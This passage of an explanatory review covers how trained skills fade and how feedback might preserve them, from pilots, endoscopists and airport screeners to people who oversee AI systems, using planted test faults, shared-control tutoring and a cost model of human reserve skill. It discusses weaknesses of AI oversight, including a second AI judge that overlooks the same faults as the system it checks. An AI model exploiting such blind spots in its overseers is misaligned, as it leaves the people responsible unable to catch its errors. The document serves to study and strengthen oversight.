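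*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis with experiments published up to 1998, but included only skills that involve movement. The table shows the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. Tatel's figures are for accuracy.

| Time without practice | All skills (1998 analysis) | Skills involving movement (2023 analysis) |
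|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

(The 1998 figure in the first row leaves out three tests on the day of training, which found no loss.)

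Each row of the table covers different tasks and different people, so the table can't trace how a single skill fades. This is why skill appears to recover by itself between the second week and the third month. There are also very few results for the longest gaps. The abstract by Arthur and colleagues gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, but their table gives 1.27, based on three results.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that accuracy falls by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. At those rates, people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

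Tatel's figures show where such an estimate comes from. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations, and the estimated loss after m months was:

0.25 + 0.08m

The loss reaches about 0.75, half the training gain, after roughly six months. The initial loss of 0.25 suggests that people lose some accuracy soon after training and then decline more slowly. But most experiments used short gaps, and only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis were longer than a year.

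Losses after workplace training may be smaller. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between loss and time.

These averages don't show whether feedback during training slows skill loss. Arthur and colleagues left feedback out of their analysis, along with other factors they considered minor or could not extract from the original studies.

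### Pilots who can fly but lose track

Airline pilots are a good group for studying fading skills, because autopilots do most of their flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

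Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. This fits the idea that pilots keep a skill partly by following what the automation is doing. But Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so some may always have been weaker at these tasks. The link is also uncertain because the study had only 16 pilots.

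Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews several older studies in which people also forgot procedures faster than they lost the ability to steer. In a 1972 simulated space-flight experiment, steering held up fairly well for three months, while performance on procedures had dropped sharply after one month. But a 1976 review that Gawron also covers found no basic difference between the two kinds of task once researchers accounted for how well organised each task was. A procedure whose steps follow naturally from one another may be as easy to remember as a movement.

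Feedback from the aircraft could be part of the explanation. If a pilot holds the nose too high, the instruments show the error within seconds. But if she loses track of her position while the autopilot is flying, nothing goes wrong, so she may not find out until she has to take over.

### Six months away from the controls

In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) trained 38 novices at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands to steer a simulated airliner with a sidestick. The novices had to correct the up-and-down angle of the nose (pitch) and the sideways tilt of the wings (roll) at the same time. Each person did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days.

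Thirteen people came back for testing only after six months, another 13 after three and six months, and the remaining 12 after two, four and six months. The earlier tests had only five runs each, to limit how much people relearned, and the final test had 25.

At each group's first test, the average error was 0.19 degrees higher in pitch and 0.58 degrees higher in roll than at the end of training. Training had reduced the errors by roughly 3.6 and 4.6 degrees, so people had lost about 5% of their improvement in pitch and 13% in roll. They had reached a good level in pitch earlier and so had practised it for longer afterwards, which usually helps people retain a skill.

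People who had been away for two, three or six months did not differ significantly in how much skill they had lost. Wijlens and colleagues conclude that skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly. They had expected the opposite, because two earlier flying experiments had found little loss at first and faster loss later.

The evidence for this curve is limited. With 12 or 13 people in a group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference between two months and six. Only one group took tests at two and four months, and each test gave its members some practice, so their later scores don't show how much people forget without practice.

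The evidence for fast relearning is better. Wijlens and colleagues described each group's progress with a curve:

error after i runs = pₐ + (1 − F)ⁱ(p₀ − pₐ)

Here p₀ is the starting error, pₐ is the level where the error would settle, and F is the learning rate. For pitch, the people who stayed away for six months had a learning rate of 0.065 in training and 0.226 when they returned. Getting halfway to their final level therefore took them about ten runs in training but fewer than three after the break. For roll, it took about 15 runs in training and just under ten after the break.

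Fast relearning helps an astronaut who can practise for an hour before a landing, but it does little for a pilot whose autopilot has just failed, because she has to fly well on her first attempt.

Everyone in the Delft experiment saw a score after every run, both in training and in the later tests. The experiment therefore can't show whether the scores helped people learn or made the skill last.

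### When a computer looks for the polyps

Operators may also lose skill while still doing the job if a machine takes over the demanding part. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation and lists skill decay as one of the main long-term effects on people.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

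Once the doctors had the AI program, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the program's introduction with the three months after. The detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This six-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

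A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison centres that carried on without AI. The doctors' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the period before to 1,382 in the period after, including those with AI, so they may have been more rushed or tired.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the program, down from 28.4% when they worked on their own a few months earlier. This is also puzzling, because randomised trials have generally found that these programs raise detection. Either the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the program could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Such changes could also explain some of the fall in detection when the doctors worked without the program.

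Deskilling is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the fall. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres in a random order and use the centres still waiting for it to estimate what would have happened anyway. It would also need to check whether detection recovers when doctors work without AI for a while.

Whatever caused the fall, ordinary practice may not have corrected it. A doctor who misses an adenoma thinks the bowel is clear, and if the adenoma becomes a cancer years later, she may never find out.

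### Refresher training

The obvious way to keep a skill is to practise it before it is needed. Kluge and Frank tested this in *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), using a simulation of process control, the work of running a plant from a control room. People learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant and later returned for a final test. In between, some had one of four kinds of refresher, ranging from repeating the start-up to rehearsing it mentally, and others had none. Those who repeated the start-up kept the skill better than those who had no refresher.

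That experiment covered weeks rather than the months or years between real emergencies. It also compared refreshers with no refresher, so it shows the value of going over the procedure again but doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

Other studies suggest that refreshers can be short. Gawron cites a 1972 review in which people usually regained their old level in fewer than half as many practice trials as they first needed. In the space-flight experiment, one warm-up run helped and five restored proficiency. In the Delft experiment, five runs restored performance after two months away but not after three.

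It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. At six months, the Delft groups that had taken earlier tests did not do significantly better than the group that had done nothing since training, and the group tested at three months had the worst average. Tatel found that people's accuracy declined more slowly when they had occasional chances to use the skill, but this finding comes from comparing different studies. Gawron describes a report on US soldiers which found that refreshers improved later performance on some tasks but not others.

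Gawron also describes a 1963 experiment that varied feedback and training time separately. Buckout, Naylor and Briggs trained 142 students for one week or three on a tracking task and a reaction-time task. A loud tone warned some students about small errors and others only about large ones. Thirty days later, students with three weeks of training did better than students with one, but the size of error that triggered the tone made no difference. Every student heard a tone, so the experiment does not show whether they would have done as well without warnings.

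### Debriefs after an exercise

In a debrief, a team or an individual reviews what happened in an exercise, why, and what to change. Military units call this an after-action review. Debriefs usually combine evaluative, corrective and process feedback.

Two meta-analyses found that debriefs have large benefits. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of people who did not. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review*, combined 61 studies and found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

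These averages don't show how much of the benefit remains after several months. They also include the effect of extra time thinking about the task, because a group that talks for 20 minutes after an exercise gets 20 more minutes of training than a group that goes home.

*Value of Debriefing During Simulated Crisis Management* (Savoldelli and colleagues, 2006) measured how debriefing affected trainee anaesthetists' non-technical skills, such as teamwork and decision-making. All 42 trainees handled two simulated emergencies, so every group did the same number of exercises. Between the two, some trainees had a spoken debrief, some had a spoken debrief with a video of their performance, and some had none. Trainees without a debrief did not improve, while both debriefed groups improved by similar amounts.

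These trainees therefore showed little measurable improvement from practice alone, and something about the debrief helped them improve. It could have been the instructor's judgement, the advice or just the chance to reflect. The second emergency followed soon after the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trainees would have coped better a year later.

A debrief has a clear advantage over a grade on every step because it comes after the exercise. Trainees have to make their decisions without help, so they can't come to rely on the feedback in the way the guidance hypothesis predicts.

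### Advice every ten decisions

Feedback can also arrive during an exercise. *Can Subjects Be Guided to Optimal Decisions?* (Carlson, 2016) tested this with 34 military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Each officer chose one of four convoy routes 250 times, trying to damage the enemy while avoiding damage to friendly forces. Two routes offered bigger gains on each trip but led to heavy losses over time, while the other two offered smaller gains but were better in the long run.

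After their first 50 choices, half the officers saw a message every ten choices. The message depended on their recent results and on whether the pattern of their decision times suggested they were still exploring the routes. Officers who were doing well and had settled on a strategy saw "Score is looking good. Stay with your strategy". Those who were doing badly but had stopped exploring saw advice to watch their losses and try other routes.

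Both groups made the same number of choices, so extra practice can't explain a difference between them. The officers with messages scored 3,618 on average and those without scored 2,782, a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations that was not statistically significant (p = 0.228). A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect is −0.3 to 1.0 standard deviations. A study would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.33, and this one had 17 per group.

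Carlson also reports the results without one unusual officer from each group, which lowers the p-value to 0.052. But one of these officers scored exceptionally high without messages and the other exceptionally low with them, so leaving both out was bound to make the messages look better.

Another problem was that the program's advice could be out of date, because it was based on the last ten choices together. In a sample record from one officer, several choices of a good route have the label that went with the advice to try other routes. Another officer complained of getting this advice after already changing strategy. The advice may have led some people to leave a good route.

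Neither group took a later test without messages, so the scores show only practice performance.

### Learning about a miss

Much of an operator's work is watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This decline disappeared when the experimenter told them whether they had caught or missed each one.

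Such messages are a form of knowledge of results. Experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, usually separate the effects of this feedback from those of practice fairly well, because all participants watch for the same time and see the same signals.

Some of the benefit of feedback can last after the feedback stops. In *Knowledge of Results and Signal Rate in Monitoring* (1963), Earl Wiener trained people with or without knowledge of results, then tested everyone without it. Those who had received it in training still detected more signals. But the experiment was much shorter than the gap between an operator's training and a real emergency.

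People may benefit from feedback without using the information in it. In *Effects of Knowledge of Results (True and False) on Vigilance Performance*, Weidenfeller, Baker and Ware (1962) gave some people false feedback and found that it improved their detection too. False messages can't teach anyone what a signal looks like, so they may work by breaking the monotony or making people feel that somebody is checking. Training that works this way would have to keep sending messages, whereas training that teaches people to recognise signals could eventually stop sending them.

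### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security has built knowledge of results into the job. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and may never see a real bomb. If they miss one, they probably won't find out at the checkpoint. A system called threat image projection therefore inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into the images of real passengers' bags. As soon as the screener decides, the system shows her whether she caught or missed the artificial threat.

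Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags in a shift and the system adds a threat to one in 50. She gets 20 graded decisions, compared with perhaps none without the system. That gives her regular feedback, but a supervisor would need results from many shifts to judge her fairly. If she catches 16 of the 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

The artificial threats also make threats more common, which matters because people miss rare things more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in pictures that resembled luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later found that newly trained airport screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare.

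More detections don't always mean better eyesight for threats, because a screener can also catch more by stopping more bags. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A screener who catches 80% of threats and wrongly stops 10% of safe bags has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If she later catches 90% of threats but wrongly stops 20% of safe bags, her d′ is still 2.12 (1.28 + 0.84). She is no better at telling threats from harmless objects, but she has become more willing to stop a bag. Airport managers may be happy with that change, though it means longer queues.

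Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that rare targets mainly make people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to detect one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of training with many targets and full feedback worked. People stayed more willing to report targets in the next stretch of the experiment, when targets were rare and they received no feedback, but they might need such bursts regularly. Each burst combined frequent targets with feedback, so either could have caused the improvement.

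The effect of feedback is also hard to separate in threat image projection, which gives screeners more threats to find, tells them how they did and records their results for supervisors. Airports normally give the feedback messages to everyone, so researchers can't use data from ordinary operations to measure what the messages add. There is no reliable effect size for the feedback alone.

Studies of off-duty training don't isolate the effect of feedback either. Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008) compared screeners who trained for several months with a program that adapted to their ability and screeners who used a different computer course. The first group improved much more at detecting threats, but the two courses differed in their pictures and difficulty as well as their feedback.

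Even if the messages work, inserted threats can teach screeners only about the kinds of threat in the system's library, and screeners might learn to notice flaws in the inserted pictures that an X-ray image of a real bomb would not have. The same risks would apply to test cases for people who oversee AI systems.

An airport could measure the effect of the messages without reducing anyone's practice. It would insert the same number of threats for every screener but show the messages to only a random half of them. After a few months, it would switch the messages off for everyone and keep inserting threats. If the screeners who had seen messages still caught more threats than the others several weeks later, without stopping more safe bags, the feedback would have built a skill.

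## How should human oversight be designed so that overseers learn?

Airport screeners can get feedback on fake threats because the system records where it put them. Most people who oversee AI systems have no such record. For example, a reviewer at a bank might check an AI system's loan decisions for faults, such as a misread income, before the bank sends them out. Faults are rare, so she has few chances to learn to recognize them. A computer can find the best move in the Tower of Hanoi by searching every state, but nobody can do that for a loan, and the bank may never find out what the right decision was. The quickest feedback may come from another AI system that overlooks the same faults.

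### Advice and tutoring

The Tower of Hanoi experiment is also a chapter of *Optimal & Game Theoretic Feedback Design for Efficient Human Performance* (Gupta, 2023), a dissertation about people who supervise automated systems. One of the dissertation's aims is to use feedback to develop operators' skills over time, beyond any effect on their current work. This experiment was the only test of that aim, and its participants were not operators.

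Another chapter uses feedback to manage workload. People searched for mines in a queue of underwater videos, each played either slowly or at three times that speed. They lost points for false alarms and for videos left waiting. In one version, a program estimated each person's workload from their performance and chose the speed. Average scores were 26.5% higher when the program chose than when people chose for themselves (p = 0.017).

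A second comparison added a third option, handing a video over to an automatic detector with an assumed accuracy of only 30%. The program's advantage rose to 50.3%, although its average score fell slightly. The gap widened because people used the new option badly. The published figures imply that people who could hand videos over scored about 16% lower than people who couldn't.

These are large gains, but Gupta measured them while the program was in charge. Nobody tested whether people chose speeds better afterwards. Workload advice can be useful in itself, but it differs from tutoring, which succeeds only if the operator eventually does well without it.

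### Who knows the right answer?

Tutoring the bank's reviewer requires knowing whether her decisions were right. Loan outcomes provide this evidence late and for only some decisions. If the AI system overstates an applicant's income and the reviewer doesn't correct it, the borrower may fall behind on payments, perhaps two years later and perhaps for another reason. If the system understates the income, the bank turns away an applicant who would have repaid and never finds out. A reviewer who learned only from outcomes would see her mistaken approvals but not her mistaken rejections, so she would probably become too strict.

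A second expert could work through the same application from the original documents, without seeing the reviewer's decision. This is slow, so the bank would have to choose which cases to recheck. If it picked 25 of every 500 at random, and one in 500 had a fault, the expert would come across a fault about once every 20 weeks. If it rechecked only the applications the reviewer had flagged, she would learn about her false alarms but never about her misses.

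Another AI system could judge all 500 within minutes. But the faults that reach the reviewer are the ones the first system failed to avoid, and a judge built on the same model is likely to overlook many of them. Suppose it recognises only 30%. If the reviewer correctly flags ten faults, it will mark about seven of them as false alarms, and she will learn to let faults like those through. A different model helps only if it makes different errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a human reviewer and a second model may rely on the same faulty reference material.

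Feedback from an AI system is less risky where people can check it against a visible result. In *CANINE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for people learning to go through a doorway with a robot guide dog. After each attempt, the coach analysed the video and told the person what to change. Ten blindfolded people trained with the coach, while ten others got general instructions. The coached group cut their door-opening time by 8.6 seconds, and the others cut theirs by 4.5 seconds. The coach also chose which part of the task to practise next, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

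Five of the coached group came back two weeks later. They had become faster at opening the door and slightly slower at the other two parts of the task, but Yu and colleagues had no comparison group for this test. Someone who gets bad advice from this coach will notice that they are still struggling to find the door handle, and can stop trusting the coach. The loan reviewer has no comparable sign that the advice was bad.

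### One fault in 500 cases

The bank can be most certain of the right answer when it has created the fault itself. Suppose the reviewer checks 500 applications a week and one in 500 contains a real fault. She will get one faulty application a week on average, and none in about 37% of weeks. A colleague can confirm a fault she catches, but one she misses may never come to light, so she is least likely to hear about the mistakes she most needs to learn from.

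If the bank adds ten applications with known faults each week, it can grade ten of the reviewer's decisions with certainty, whatever she decides. But she now sees 11 faults in 510 applications, so the fault rate rises from 0.2% to 2.2%.

The higher fault rate could lead her to flag more applications without making her any better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. Suppose she started out catching 80% of faults and wrongly flagging 5% of sound applications. Her d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced for airport screeners, would be about 2.5. Someone who weighs misses against false alarms consistently should flag more readily when faults become more common. If she adjusted fully to the new rate, she would catch about 96% of faults and wrongly flag about 25% of sound applications, or roughly 125 false alarms a week instead of 25, with the same d′. Real people probably adjust less than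 this, but a bank that counted only the faults she caught would mistake the change for learning.

Some of this shift may be welcome, since the X-ray search experiments found that people tend to miss rare things. Test faults also make looking for faults more rewarding. At her original rates, the reviewer flags about 26 applications a week and is right about once. With the test faults, she flags about 34 and is right about nine times. But ten of every 11 faults she sees are now artificial, and she may start to treat a suspicious application as a test even when it is a real person's mortgage application.

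The bank could instead put the ten test faults in a separate weekly set of 50 applications. This would not change the fault rate in her live work, but she would know she was taking a test and might check more carefully than usual. No experiment seems to have compared these two arrangements for people who oversee AI systems.

How useful the practice is also depends on which faults the bank plants. Swapping two digits in an income is easy, and reviewers who practise on such faults will get better at finding them. But an AI system might never make that error, and its real faults might come from counting a one-off bonus as regular salary. Gan and Gan point out that tests with planted errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error planted, so an organisation should plant the kinds it needs people to find. The best material is probably real faults that reviewers missed, with the details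 changed. But the bank will have few of these, and none of the kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

Ten test faults a week are also too few to track one person's skill closely. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The reviewer would need ten weeks to see 100 test faults, and even then her estimated d′ of 2.5 could be off by half a point in either direction.

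Planted errors can show when reviewers are missing mistakes, as well as teach them to catch more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these errors canaries and suggest that an organisation should respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect to be punished for each miss have a good reason to flag everything.

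A test application can alert a manager that a reviewer missed something, but to teach the reviewer, the bank has to show her what she missed, preferably while she still remembers the application. The planning-tutor experiment suggests that the bad mark and the explanation both matter, since only people who got both clearly improved. The bank also has to make sure that any test application she approves goes no further.

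### Help that leaves room to learn

Designers can also change the help people get while they work. Constant help takes away practice, but a beginner with no help may do serious damage. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) argue for what they call learning-compatible performance support, in which the assistant keeps performance high while the person still learns the task or maintains the skill.

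Their method, Stochastic Q-Bumpers, calculates how much worse the learner's action is than the best one, as the planning tutor did to grade clicks. If the gap is below a set threshold, the learner's action stands. Above the threshold, the program may replace it with the best action, and is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. With a threshold of 5 points, the program always allows a mistake that loses 3 points but will probably replace one that loses 40. The learner sees what her small mistakes lead to and is usually spared the effects of the worst ones.

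The method needs accurate action values, which a designer can calculate for a simulator but rarely for a loan decision. It can also make credit assignment harder. If the program corrects a mistake without telling the learner, she sees a good result follow a bad action and may conclude that the action was fine.

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need those values and tests it on people. The method applies to shared control, in which a person and a program steer together. Ordinary shared control blends their inputs, weighting the program's by α and the person's by 1 − α. At α = 0.8, the program does most of the steering.

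Proximal State Nudging adds a learnability score for each situation:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

These invented numbers show how it works for a learner driver:

| Situation | Reward with help | Reward without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Tight bend | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Spin that nobody can stop | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The straight road is too easy to teach the driver much and the spin is too hard, so the bend scores highest. The program converts the differences to a scale from 0 to 1 and searches a few steps ahead for a route that combines high learnability with good performance. In the full method, it also gives the driver more control where learnability is high, reducing its own share to α × (1 − learnability). If α is 0.8 and the bend scores 0.75, the program's share falls to 0.2. The driver therefore meets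 tight bends more often and does most of the steering in them.

The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. The score measures how much the help improves the result, which is slightly different. If the program can rescue almost anyone, the improvement will also be large in situations far beyond the learner's ability. The method assumes that people learn most where help makes the biggest difference, and the studies test that assumption only indirectly.

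In a simulated spacecraft landing, computer programs trained with Proximal State Nudging did better on their own than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method. Srivastava and colleagues then ran two driving-simulator studies, each with 30 people, mostly university students. Ten practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary shared control and ten without help.

In the racing study, everyone drove two laps alone, then two practice laps with or without help, then two more alone. Proximal State Nudging improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did, but people who practised without help improved significantly more than either group. Those trained with Proximal State Nudging drove more smoothly and more like an expert. The argument for the method is that it was safer, because its trainees had about half as many collisions during practice as people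 without help.

The other study gave people four practice attempts at parallel parking. Proximal State Nudging produced the largest improvements, but the clear differences were mainly on a transfer test, which used a starting angle people had not seen before. On that test, the gain was more than seven times that of people trained with ordinary shared control. The transfer result is more interesting than a repeat of the practised task, but the ratio is less impressive than it sounds because it depends heavily on how little the comparison group improved. For example, a gain of 7 seconds would be seven times a gain of 1 second, but 14 times a gain of half a second.

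With ten people per group, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations or more for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Statistically significant results from groups this small tend to overestimate the effect. The parking study also used a simplified version of the method, in which the program guided each driver to the most learnable of eight starting positions, based on scores from 17 earlier novices. The scores did not change during the study, so the drivers may all have practised from much the same position. A well-chosen starting position alone might explain the benefit.

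Srivastava and colleagues tested everyone in the same session and suggest longer studies of retention as a next step. Driving also differs from most oversight because a driver who hits a parked car finds out immediately. The researchers suggest applying the idea to AI-assisted programming, where the assistant could supply a whole function or just a line. For the loan reviewer, it might mean hiding the AI system's verdict on applications that she can almost judge alone. No experiment has tested either version.

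### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

These methods assume that an organisation wants its people to keep learning. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why it may stop paying for that as its AI improves. In the model, human reviewers work with an automated checker that occasionally fails, and the evidence from each source adds up:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline of 0.25 is what people can detect without special training. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, and the organisation chooses how much to provide by minimising its total expected cost, including the harm from missed errors. Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound cases throughout. The table shows three organisations with different checkers, after the checker has worked for a long time.

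| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker contributes 16 to d′², compared with 0.48 from the reviewers' skill. One more unit of skill would raise detection by about 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by nearly 16 points when it is down. Because the checker usually works, the organisation sees little reason to pay for skill.

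The organisation is right on average. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During failures, however, the one with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether it should preserve more skill depends on whether it aims to reduce total harm or to guarantee some protection at the worst moment. In the model, guaranteeing that people can always catch half the errors on their own adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker and nothing for the other two.

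Retraining people after the checker fails comes too late to help with the first decisions after the failure. If 10% of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the skill it needs.

All these figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The model does not include feedback, and it covers only failures that somebody notices. It also assumes that a good checker makes human skill less useful, though some tools are more valuable when experts use them. The model does show that an organisation can lose its fallback without anyone being careless, since its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

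Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and everyone takes an operating test each year. Gan and Gan suggest a similar system for people who check AI work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking and regular tests on cases with known answers.

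Evidence from aviation gives this some support. In a study they cite of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well pilots flew a manual approach. But pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways, and flying an approach is very different from reading loan applications.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising AI agents weakens the attention and expertise the job requires. They recommend measures such as regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and having overseers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

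To get feedback on her judgement, the loan reviewer needs to record her view before she sees the AI system's verdict. Otherwise, her approval doesn't show what she would have decided on her own, so nobody can grade her judgement. Her approvals may also become training data for the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers will approve whatever is easy to skim, and that developers will then train systems to produce more output like that.

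Evidence that automation causes lasting loss of skill is limited. It includes research on older kinds of automation, people's own reports of losing concentration, and the colonoscopy study, whose result has an uncertain cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews recent experiments with mixed results. In one on high-school mathematics, students who had unrestricted AI help did worse once it was removed, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this. Another, on a decision task with changing conditions, found neither a later loss of skill nor any learning. The harm seems to depend on the kind of help, so designers may be able to reduce it.

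It can also be reasonable to let some skills go. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and bridges are no less safe. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if a second checker still works, the decision can safely be delayed, or outside experts can arrive in time. Delay is possible for a bank, which can stop issuing loans for two days, but not for a pilot in flight. Organisations can also tell people to flag more cases during a failure. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection with the weakest reserve from 21.5% to 50.6%, without any extra skill.

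Mitchell and colleagues respond to two other objections. The first is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for people to authorise while it runs. This difference is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The second objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that the rules already call for oversight. Their first reason is stronger, since rules can change.

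A sensible test of whether staff should keep a skill is whether the organisation would need it before other help could arrive. Even then, not everyone needs it. Someone has to be able to work out the right answer to test the AI checker, create realistic test faults and settle disagreements, but a bank might manage with a few such experts, provided that they practise.

### Finding out what overseers can do alone

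An organisation has to know what its people can do without AI to decide whether to worry about their skills. Trattner proposes a fact-checking experiment with four groups, a design that would also suit other kinds of review. One group sees the AI's verdict first, another judges the evidence before seeing the verdict, a third practises without AI, and the fourth spends the time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone judges new claims without AI.

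The main measure, the epistemic transfer effect, is the difference in later accuracy between two kinds of practice. Suppose people who practised with AI and saw the evidence first later get 70% right, people who practised without AI get 76%, and people who did something unrelated get 65%. The AI-assisted group then scores 5 points higher than the group with no practice and 6 points lower than the group that practised unaided. In this example, people learned something from practising with AI, but less than they would have learned from practising without it. A study with only one of these comparisons could report either a benefit or a harm, depending on which comparison it made.

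A second measure, tool-removal cost, is how much performance drops immediately when the tool is taken away. If people get 85% right with the AI and 68% without it, the drop is 17 points. This shows only that the tool is useful. It isn't evidence of dependence, since even someone whose arithmetic has never declined can do much worse without a calculator.

This is a plan for an experiment, and Trattner does not report results from the full version. Applying it to the loan reviewer would require applications with known answers, which the bank would also need for its test faults.

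### How good is the evidence for each design?

A strong grade would require a randomised experiment in which people who oversee AI systems are tested without help weeks or months later. None of the proposals has had one.

| Design | Best evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Refresher experiments in process control, and links between recent practice and pilots' performance | Moderate for practised procedures, untested for checking AI work |
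| Test faults with immediate feedback | Vigilance and visual search experiments | Moderate for short-term detection, weak for lasting skill |
| Program that manages workload | Mine-search experiments | Moderate for current performance, untested for learning |
| AI coach that explains errors after each attempt | One experiment with ten people per group, and five people retested after two weeks | Weak |
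| Help that steers people towards learnable situations | Two same-day driving studies with ten people per condition | Weak |
| Help that blocks only large mistakes | Computer simulations | Very weak for people |
| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | Arguments based on how people anchor on advice | Untested for learning |
| Minimum level of human skill | A mathematical model, and practice rules in other industries | Untested |

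Older, simpler designs have more evidence behind them, partly because researchers have had decades to study them. A bank could act now by giving its reviewers some applications to judge without AI and promptly telling them how they did on those with known answers. This would slow the work somewhat, but the bank could use the same cases to check whether the reviewers were improving.

### What European law requires

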